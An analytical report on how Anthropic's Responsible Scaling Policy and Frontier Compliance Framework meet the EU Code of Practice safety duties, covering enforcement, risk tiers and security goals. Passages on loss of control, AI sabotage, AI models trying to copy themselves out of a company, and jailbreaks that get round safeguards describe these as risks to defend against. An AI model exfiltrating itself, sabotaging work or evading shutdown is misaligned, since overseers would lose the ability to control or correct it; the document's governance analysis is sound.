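# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its safety obligations under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

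## What Anthropic owes under the Code, and who can enforce it

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, has been a signatory of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") since August 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code for the European Commission to give developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to developers of the most capable models. Under that chapter, a developer writes down how it assesses and reduces the risk of large-scale harm, follows that plan, and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such developers.

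Anthropic already had a roughly similar document, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which is its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models and dates from September 2023. The RSP covers part of what the Code requires, and Anthropic relies on its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) for the rest. The company introduced the FCF in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) to comply with that law, also known as SB 53. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments describes the FCF as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and the RSP as its own view of what best practice should be. The RSP alone is therefore not enough to determine whether Anthropic meets its European obligations.

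### From the AI Act to the Code

The obligations start with the AI Act, which places extra duties on any company that puts a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk on the EU market. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to businesses and people further down the value chain.

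Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model is classified as having systemic risk if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 52(1), reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will.

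There is little doubt that the Code's safety chapter covers Anthropic's leading models. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had chaired the drafting of the chapter issued a statement that named Claude 4 Opus as an example of a model within its scope, along with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The statement appears at the top of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the official text on a website the non-profit runs. The experts' statement has no legal force as a classification. Anthropic's signature is also limited evidence that its models are covered, because the Commission lets companies without such models sign the chapter too.

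Four duties follow for the provider of a model in the class. They take up less than a page in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at the level of the EU, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
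- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep up adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

That wording is too general to guide compliance on its own, so the Code supplies the detail. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard adopted by a European standards body at the Commission's request. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have since confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose.

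Following the Code still protects a signatory less than following a harmonised standard would. Article 55(2) attaches a "presumption of conformity" to harmonised standards, whereas it only lets providers use codes to demonstrate compliance. On that wording, a signatory that follows the Code has good evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can examine whether it actually does.

### What the signature changes

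The Code is voluntary, but the duties under the Act are mandatory. The European Commission states in its questions and answers on the final text that the Code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's FAQ on signing. Withdrawing would not change Anthropic's obligations under Article 55.

If Anthropic left the Code, it would have to prove its compliance differently. A provider outside the Code must show "alternative adequate means", report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares those measures with the Code's own, so the Code remains the benchmark even for providers outside it. Such a provider may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office knows less about what it does.

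The Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. However, it could not fine Anthropic just for failing to carry out one of the Code's measures. It would have to find a breach of the AI Act, and the missed measure would be evidence of one.

Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code (CADE, *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). It praised the Code's principles and described the Code's mandatory frameworks as building on the RSP. On 1 August, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Anthropic was among the first signatories and that Meta had declined to sign.

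Anthropic signed all three chapters of the Code: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic as a signatory without qualification. The only partial signatory listed is xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright obligations. Anthropic's signature does not automatically cover later versions of the Code. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years and invite signatories to sign again if it changes.

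### The ten commitments and the four named risks

The Safety and Security chapter consists of ten commitments, each divided into more detailed measures. In the order and under the headings of the official text, they are:

1. Safety and Security Framework: adopt a state-of-the-art document on how the company manages systemic risk, implement it, update it and give the AI Office access to it.
2. Systemic risk identification: identify the systemic risks that stem from the model.
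3. Systemic risk analysis: analyse each of those risks, through model evaluations and estimates of harm among other means.
4. Systemic risk acceptance determination: set criteria for what risk is acceptable, and decide by them whether to proceed with the model.
5. Safety mitigations: put appropriate safeguards on the model throughout its life.
6. Security mitigations: protect the model and its infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
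7. Safety and Security Model Reports: report to the AI Office on the model, its risks and its safeguards before placing it on the market, and keep the report current.
8. Systemic risk responsibility allocation: define who in the company answers for systemic risk, give those people resources and promote a healthy risk culture.
9. Serious incident reporting: track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures.
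10. Additional documentation: keep records of how the company implements the chapter, and publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports where necessary.

Commitment 6 covers the Act's cybersecurity duty, and Commitment 9 covers its duty to report serious incidents. Most of the others spell out the duty to assess and mitigate risk. Under them, the company identifies a risk, analyses it and judges whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process before going ahead.

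Signatories write their own criteria for what counts as "acceptable", which gives them a lot of discretion. But they have to justify those criteria to the AI Office, and they have agreed to interpret every commitment in light of the chapter's purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A signatory that followed the wording of a measure without reducing the risk would therefore have a weak defence.

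Nor may a signatory choose which dangers to look at. Appendix 1.4 of the chapter fixes four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess for every model in the class:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier for malicious actors to design or acquire.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
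- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, by persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

These four risks are a minimum. A signatory must also search for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four. The Code includes them only in the wider search, so a signatory must consider them but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that type.

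### When the duties apply

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to any model a provider places on the EU market from that day on. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rule in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*. Claude 4 Opus was already on the EU market when the chairs named it in July 2025, so it falls under the later deadline. Anthropic owes the full set of duties for each systemic-risk model it has first placed on that market since 2 August 2025.

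For the first year, the AI Office had to supervise duties it had no formal powers to enforce. In its questions and answers on the final Code, the Commission also promised that if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would not regard them as having broken the Code or reproach them for violating the Act. The Office would assume good faith and help them towards full compliance. The FAQ on signing is more guarded and says only that the AI Office will "not necessarily" consider the commitments broken. The FAQ explains that the Code had only just appeared, on 10 July 2025, and that some measures, such as the cybersecurity ones, take time to put in place.

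Both versions described how the regulator would react, but left the duties in force. The more generous one applied only until 2 August 2026, when the Commission would start enforcing full compliance, with fines. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, but it did not change the date when enforcement against model providers starts, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted in a client alert.

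### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's provisions on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so Anthropic does not face 27 national regulators over them. The Act assigns some powers to the AI Office and others to the Commission, but the difference matters little because the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission. Anthropic is American, but "a US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," as Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin put it in The Next Web.

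The Commission's mildest power is to request information. *Article 91* lets it demand the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can also evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code.

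The European Commission's most drastic power comes from Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets it request that a provider mitigate a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. If the provider offers commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the duties of all general-purpose model providers, but omits Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties at issue here. The Commission can demand that a provider mitigate a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a general power to make providers comply with their obligations, which is broader than the power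 in Article 93. The omission may matter little in practice, because the Commission can fine a breach of Article 55 directly and, where necessary and appropriate, can restrict or withdraw a model without such an evaluation.

The fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes 500 million euros. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine, each requiring intent or negligence: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to comply with a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for the information and access offences, but the consolidated text of July 2026 sets the same ceiling for all four. A company that had managed its risks well could therefore still receive the maximum fine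 for misleading the regulator about them.

Before it fines a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account commitments made under a code of practice. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were expected to receive smaller fines. But the legal provision does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower a fine, and signing might not help a company much if it then ignored the Code.

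The AI Office's first tool of choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. People who work with model providers, and companies that build on their models, can also report suspected breaches to the Office in confidence.

Staffing may be the tighter constraint. In July 2025, the chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Ten months later, Christoph still described the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cited a Pour Demain report that recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

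## Which Anthropic document answers the EU duty, and how it changed

### What the Code asks for

Commitment 1 obliges each signatory to have a Safety and Security Framework. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, the Framework describes in broad terms how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk, including measures it has planned but not yet introduced. It must also contain some specific items:

- the "trigger points" in a model's life at which the company will run extra, lighter evaluations, with reasons for choosing them;
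- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including the company's risk tiers and the safeguards each tier would call for;
- an estimate of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- whether and how outsiders, such as governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model;
- who in the company is responsible for systemic risk, and how the company updates the Framework.

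The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. It must give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework and each update within five business days of confirming them. It must review the Framework at least every 12 months from the model's market launch, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework has become inadequate or the company is not following it. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

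Commitment 1 does not require the company to publish the Framework, and Commitment 10 requires only a summary, and only where necessary. The AI Office may therefore have a Framework that the public has never seen.

Anthropic has published two documents that could meet the EU duty. The table combines the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the known versions of the FCF.

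| Date | Document | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | RSP 1.0 | First version |
| October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | New capability thresholds determine when stronger safeguards apply |
| March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | ASL-3 security standard covers fewer kinds of insider |
| December 2025 | FCF | First version, for SB 53 |
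| February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Complete rewrite |
| March 2026 | FCF | Scope includes harmful manipulation |
| 2 April 2026 | RSP 3.1 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit statement that Anthropic may pause |
| 29 April 2026 | RSP 3.2 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external review of Risk Reports |
| May 2026 | RSP 3.3 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
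| July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff see fully unredacted Risk Reports |

### The RSP when Anthropic signed

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) was at version 2.2, which was built around a promise to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. According to Anthropic's transparency page of August 2025, the policy had capability thresholds for two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and autonomous AI research. That page named no other framework.

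Anthropic gave two main reasons for signing the Code. It had long argued that frontier developers should have to document how they identify, assess and reduce risks, and the Code made this a baseline. It also thought flexible safety standards would help Europe adopt AI, which by one analysis could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s.

Anthropic said that the Code's frameworks "build upon" the RSP. This could mean that the Code borrowed from the RSP, or that Anthropic's own Framework would be an extended version of it. Under either reading, Anthropic did not promise to use the RSP itself as its Framework.

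In the statement, Anthropic also called for flexibility, arguing that the industry was still learning how to assess the risks in the Code and that different risks need different methods. It gave its latest RSP update as an example, saying that version 2.2 had clarified which attackers the ASL-3 security standard covers. The change narrowed the standard. Previously, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting round the model's safeguards) is more likely than theft to cause that. The argument is plausible, but the change shows that flexibility can weaken a standard as well as improve it.

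Until the FCF appeared in December 2025, the RSP was the only Anthropic framework that outsiders could compare with the Code. The Future of Life Institute (2025) made such a comparison in November and listed only RSP 2.2 for Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that month, so if the model was in the systemic-risk class, a Framework was already due. Anthropic may have used the RSP as its Framework, given the AI Office an unpublished document, or relied on the Office's promised leniency in the first year.

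### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published the FCF on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's announcement listed three risk areas: cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. It did not mention the EU or harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that every signatory of the Code must assess.

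Legal consequences may partly explain why Anthropic keeps the two documents separate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise in the FCF therefore carries a legal risk in California that the same promise in a voluntary policy may not. The only reason Anthropic itself gives is that the RSP sets out its view of best practice, which may differ from what the law requires.

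A second version of the FCF followed in March 2026. It appears in a copy, saved on 20 March, of a list of company policies kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The copy is titled Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, quotes this version and lists no later one.

According to the Institute, the March version has two tiers of capability for each of four risks. For cyber offence, the lower tier is meaningful assistance to an attacker and the upper is fully autonomous operations. The Institute marks the fourth risk, harmful manipulation, as "new". Its tiers are building the infrastructure of an influence campaign and running a campaign autonomously. Anthropic's approach to this risk is still exploratory. The FCF mainly covers models that Anthropic releases externally. It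 also covers some internal uses, and Anthropic is still developing separate processes for others.

Anthropic therefore seems to have added harmful manipulation to the FCF between 19 December 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic included it when describing the FCF on its transparency page in July 2026.

It is harder to establish whether the FCF names the Code. The passages the Institute quotes on risk identification and risk tolerance do not mention it. The July 2026 transparency page lists other commitments beside the RSP and FCF, namely a G7 code of conduct and two sets of pledges made in Seoul, but not the EU Code. The clearest link is in the February 2026 post announcing RSP 3.0, where Anthropic (2026) named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's codes of practice as sources of framework requirements, which it meets through "public documentation including its Frontier Compliance Framework".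 The FCF is therefore the best candidate for Anthropic's EU Framework, but the word "including" means there may be other relevant documents.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the RSP

The first two versions of the RSP used if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, before going further. Anthropic considers this approach a partial success. It led the company to build the ASL-3 safeguards, which it activated in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first RSP.

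Anthropic gave three reasons for abandoning the structure at higher levels:

- The thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
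- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the think tank RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said that doing so would have gone against the policy's purpose.

The new RSP adds an argument about collective action. The total risk from AI depends on all developers, but the old policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. If Anthropic paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. That could make the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen and says it is preparing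 for it.

The argument depends on whether the good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier outweighs the risk its own models add, and on whether a firm promise to pause would lead competitors to make one too. Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides. Competitors copied the first RSP, but the thresholds did not produce the consensus about risk that Anthropic had hoped for.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models and to share policy recommendations with governments. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would not gain significantly from using or stealing the model.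 Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting such recommendations alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match their overall level of risk reduction, delaying if necessary.

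These promises depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic ties to its threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crossed that threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Version 3.4 also clarifies that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The same threshold helps determine when external review of a Risk Report is mandatory, so these revisions affect when Anthropic's strongest remaining obligations begin.

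In the new RSP, Anthropic writes that the policy may serve some regulatory requirements but is "not designed to be comprehensive", because it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Where the law requires more or something different, Anthropic will use separate documents. Its example is SB 53, not the AI Act. Version 3.4 is the newest version of the RSP listed in METR's *Published company policies*.

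### Critics of version 3

The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute objected most to the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment. The Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse this "walk-back" and replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. It still gave Anthropic the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-, and criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their own pledges to pause.

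Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) raises a serious objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If the policy's industry recommendations describe what safety requires, then a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough. Anthropic replies that no company can make the industry safe alone, but that answers only part of the objection, because Anthropic could still meet the recommendations for its own models.

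Mowshowitz also wrote that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment", which is an overstatement. Anthropic commits, for instance, to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months and to commissioning a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. But most of the firm commitments concern procedure and disclosure, and the board can change them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

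Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* attributes the problem to the need for capital to stay at the frontier, which it says puts even a company founded for the sake of safety under pressure to maximise profit. Before version 3 appeared, Stelling and colleagues had warned of a related danger, that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure their risk against competitors'. They also found that the earlier RSP met only 34% of their weighted criteria, although it scored highest of the 12 frameworks they assessed.

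Anthropic came closest to answering its critics in version 3.1. After readers pointed out unclear wording, it added that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the RSP does not require it. It also added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover. These additions make clear that version 3 allows a pause, but they do not address the critics' complaint that Anthropic no longer has to pause.

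### What the Code caused

SB 53's influence is the easiest to trace. The law explains why the FCF exists, why Anthropic published it when it did, and why it refers to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, which are the law's figures.

The March 2026 version of the FCF shows signs of the Code's influence, though the link is inferred. The document uses the term "systemic risk", where SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk". It uses risk tiers with safety margins to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as Measure 4.1 of the Code requires. Its coverage of harmful manipulation is stronger evidence, because the Code names that risk and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not. Anthropic might have added it for other reasons, since Google DeepMind's framework also covers manipulation. Still, the EU vocabulary and the EU-specified risk together make the Code the most likely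 cause.

The RSP shows much less sign of the Code's influence. Anthropic attributes version 3 to ambiguous thresholds, politics and the limits of acting alone. It traces the Risk Reports to a safeguards report from May 2025, two months before the final Code appeared. The RSP's changelog would satisfy one of the Code's requirements, but it too is older than the Code. Anthropic also says that the principles behind the RSP and similar policies helped shape early regulation, including the EU's.

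The law may have indirectly helped Anthropic loosen the RSP. Once the FCF contained Anthropic's legal commitments, the company could loosen the RSP without changing them, and it did so about two months later. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Anthropic has not given it as a reason.

Anthropic's published documents do not show whether it has also given the AI Office an unpublished framework written for the EU. Such a framework would be easy to produce, since METR (2025) released a free template in August 2025 based mainly on the Safety and Security chapter. The Code would let Anthropic keep the framework confidential, and the gap between signing in August and publishing the FCF in December gives some reason to suspect that it exists. If it does, the public can judge Anthropic only by the FCF and the RSP, because only the AI Office has the actual Framework.

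## How Anthropic's policies compare with the Code, duty by duty

The RSP alone would not satisfy the Code's safety chapter. It has no thresholds for cyber offence or harmful manipulation, and it does not oblige Anthropic to report on every new model before release. The FCF covers the missing risks, so Anthropic's compliance depends mostly on that document and on whatever the company sends the AI Office confidentially. However, the RSP goes further than the Code on internal governance and publication.

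The table compares version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect in July 2026, with Commitments 2 to 8 and 10 in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter. The evidence on the FCF is more limited, consisting of Anthropic's own summary, the Institute's quotations from the March 2026 version, and a changelog that Zhu (2026) reproduces in *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI companies revise their safety frameworks.

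| Duty under the Code | RSP 3.4 | FCF | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Identify systemic risks, including the four specified ones | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | All four specified risks | RSP falls short; FCF covers the four |
| 3. Analyse each risk and estimate its probability and severity | Risk Reports assess the threats above | Tiered evaluations for all four risks | RSP too narrow; FCF closer |
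| 4. Set measurable tiers and proceed only if risk is acceptable | Thresholds, but no general duty to stop | Two tiers per risk, with safety margins | RSP falls short; FCF closer |
| 5. Apply robust safety mitigations | ASL-3 or better against weapons risks | Approach to mitigations for all four risks | Strong on weapons, less clear elsewhere |
| 6. Set and meet a security goal that includes insiders | ASL-3, which excludes sophisticated insiders | Protection of model weights, security audits | Doubtful on insiders |
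| 7. Give the AI Office a Model Report by release | Risk Report every three to six months | Summary mentions no Model Report | RSP falls short; a confidential report could fill the gap |
| 8. Allocate responsibility and promote a healthy risk culture | Responsible officer, board oversight, staff reporting | Summary does not cover it | RSP largely meets it and partly exceeds it |
| 10. Keep records and publish summaries where necessary | Publishes redacted reports; no retention period | Published | RSP exceeds it on publication, not on records |

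Anthropic has updated the FCF twice since March 2026, on 8 June and 24 July, mainly to carry over changes from its voluntary policy, the RSP. In July, for example, it revised the upper tier for sabotage and loss of control to match the automated research threshold in RSP 3.4, which had taken effect 16 days earlier. Zhu also found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the FCF from the portal that hosts it, which makes the FCF's list of changes hard to check.

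### Which risks the policies cover

The RSP has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and the second if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The other two thresholds concern AI systems that could carry out sabotage and AI that automates research, so they cover much of the Code's loss-of-control category. The RSP has no threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons, cyber offence, or harmful manipulation.

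The RSP also sets a higher threshold of harm than the Code. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals across several EU countries could be a systemic risk under the Code without being catastrophic in that sense.

The FCF covers all four specified risks, but Anthropic added tiers for harmful manipulation only on 2 March 2026 and calls them "nascent" in its changelog. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires measurable tiers for each specified risk and allows other criteria only for additional risks that a signatory has identified itself. Anthropic's published frameworks therefore lacked the required tiers for harmful manipulation for the first seven months that the duties applied. This period fell within the AI Office's year of leniency, and an unpublished framework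 may have contained the missing tiers.

Commitment 2 also requires a structured search for other risks, such as risks to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes, or from the concentration of power. The signatory lists candidate risks, analyses them, decides which are systemic and develops scenarios for how each could cause harm. Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but outside the RSP. Version 3.0 of the RSP dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's announcement. That list would have partly served the purpose of the Code's search.

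### Whether Anthropic may proceed when risk is high

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It judges this using its capability tiers, which must include at least one the model has not reached, and a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate the model's abilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary.

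The RSP lets Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether to proceed. They approve a Risk Report that assesses the risk left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The RSP sets no level of risk at which they must stop, except in certain situations that depend on competitors. The Code's Measures 4.1 and 4.2 do not mention benefits, so a dangerous but very useful model could be acceptable under the RSP but not under the Code.

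The RSP also allows marginal risk analysis, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already create. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument to justify proceeding while industry-wide risk is high, the Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. These requirements make the argument harder to use, but the board and the Trust may still approve a model that poses a high absolute risk.

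The Code gives this argument some support:

- Signatories write their own acceptance criteria, and the capabilities of other companies' models are among the information they may gather.
- The Code describes weapons and cyber risks partly in terms of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", which implies a comparison with what attackers can already do.
- Commitment 6 exempts a model from its security duties if a more capable model is freely available for download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

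But the Code limits such comparisons. Under Appendix 2, a signatory has reduced duties in several areas if it can show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The signatory also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including access to its parameters if another company made it. Anthropic would not normally have access to the parameters of a closed model from OpenAI or Google.

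Measure 4.2 also refers to risks "stemming from the model". If Claude gave a terrorist substantial help, that help would stem from Claude even if a competitor's model could have provided it. The measure most plausibly allows Anthropic to use competitors' models as evidence of how much difference its own model makes, but still requires Anthropic to find the risk from its own model acceptable.

In the RSP, Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution to that risk is small. The AI Office could cite such an acknowledgement against a claim that the risk was acceptable.

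The FCF's tiers and safety margins are closer to what the Code requires. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, goes further and turns Measure 4.2 into a simple rule that the company proceeds with a model only if it deems the risk acceptable.

Strict rules of this kind give a company a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this problem with the old policy was one justification for the rewrite. The Code's tiers create the same incentive, and the Code guards against it mainly through outside testing and unredacted reports to the AI Office.

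### Safeguards and security

Commitment 5 requires safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks or retraining a model to remove its refusals. Anthropic commits in the RSP to keeping its protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as ASL-3. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find flaws, and controls on who may bypass the classifiers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak against its newest classifiers.

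Anthropic's cyber safeguards are not part of the RSP, so in practice the company protects against more risks than the policy covers. Anthropic restricts risky uses such as searching for software vulnerabilities, though security professionals can apply for access on some models. It also gave Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber skills, to selected partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work.

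Commitment 6 requires a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers the company's defences must stop. These must include outside groups equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to a million euros and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. They must also include insiders, such as senior managers and researchers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that try to copy themselves out.

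ASL-3 does not cover threats from sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Many senior researchers and industrial spies would fall into one of those groups, so a Security Goal copied from ASL-3 would probably be too narrow for the Code.

Anthropic's reasons for the exclusion also do not cover every risk in the Code. Besides its argument about weapons, it reasoned that the threat from automated research came from sabotage by AI systems rather than theft. Neither argument applies to cyber offence, where a state agency might need only one stolen copy of a model.

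The Code is more flexible about how a company deals with insiders. It lists background checks, staff training, isolated environments for models and checks for tampering with training data, but a signatory may use alternatives that achieve the same objectives. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, which would address insiders more directly than ASL-3 does. The FCF may also help, since Zhu found that Anthropic moved its security audit commitments from the RSP to it.

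### A release six weeks after a Risk Report

To illustrate the difference in timing, suppose Anthropic published a Risk Report on 3 August 2026 and released a new top model in the EU on 14 September.

| Date | Required by the Code | Required by RSP 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 September 2026 | Full assessment of the model's systemic risks and a finding that they are acceptable | No new Risk Report |
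| 14 September 2026 | Unredacted Model Report to the AI Office | Published risk analysis, but only if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |
| 5 October 2026 | Last day for the full Model Report if a delay is allowed | Nothing further |
| 3 November 2026 to 3 February 2027 | Updates if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | Next Risk Report, which must cover the new model |
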